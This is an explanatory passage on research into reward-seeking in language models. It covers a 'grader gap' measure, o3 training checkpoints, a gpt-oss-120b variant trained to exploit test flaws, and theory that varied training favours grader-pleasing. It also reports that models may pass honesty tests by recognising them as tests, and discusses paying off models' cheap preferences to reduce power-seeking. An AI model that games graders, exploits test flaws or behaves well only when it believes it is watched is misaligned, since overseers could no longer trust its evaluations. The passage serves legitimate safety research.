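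Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded a certain style of code and that the developer preferred the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is how often the first copy used the style minus how often the second did. If the first used it 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favor. A model that follows the developer has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero.

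Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, but it stayed small when the documents put two other authorities, such as users and developers, in conflict. Later versions' honesty also depended more on what they believed the grader rewarded. In one test, a model had to promise not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The late version's honesty depended much more than the earlier version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

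The researchers checked the method on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. On one coding style, its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A similarly trained version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which fits Redwood's view that it had learned the habit less strongly. These results make the measure fairly credible, though the o3 result comes from one training run.

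*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a reason to expect more of this. Its mathematical framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings. If a developer spreads 10,000 training attempts over 10 kinds of task, a habit that works on only one kind has 1,000 chances to be rewarded. If the same attempts are spread over 1,000 kinds, it has 10. Trying to please the grader can be rewarded in all 10,000 attempts either way. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start.

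Varied training may therefore reduce conflict among a model's tendencies by strengthening one that its developers did not want. Such a model would behave consistently, but we could not predict its behavior well from its instructions alone. We would have to know what it believes the grader rewards and whether it thinks anyone is grading. It might also pass honesty tests because it recognizes them as tests.

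Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes something close to a side payment. If a model has unintended wants that take few resources to satisfy, possibly including reward-seeking, developers could satisfy them as long as they do not catch the model acting dangerously. The model would then gain less from taking power away from its developers and have more reason to reveal what it wants. In Barnard and Simon's terms, the developers would be offering an inducement to a member that cannot quit but might do harm. Zhou and Ackerman's result suggests that developers should first check whether the inducement changes what the model does.
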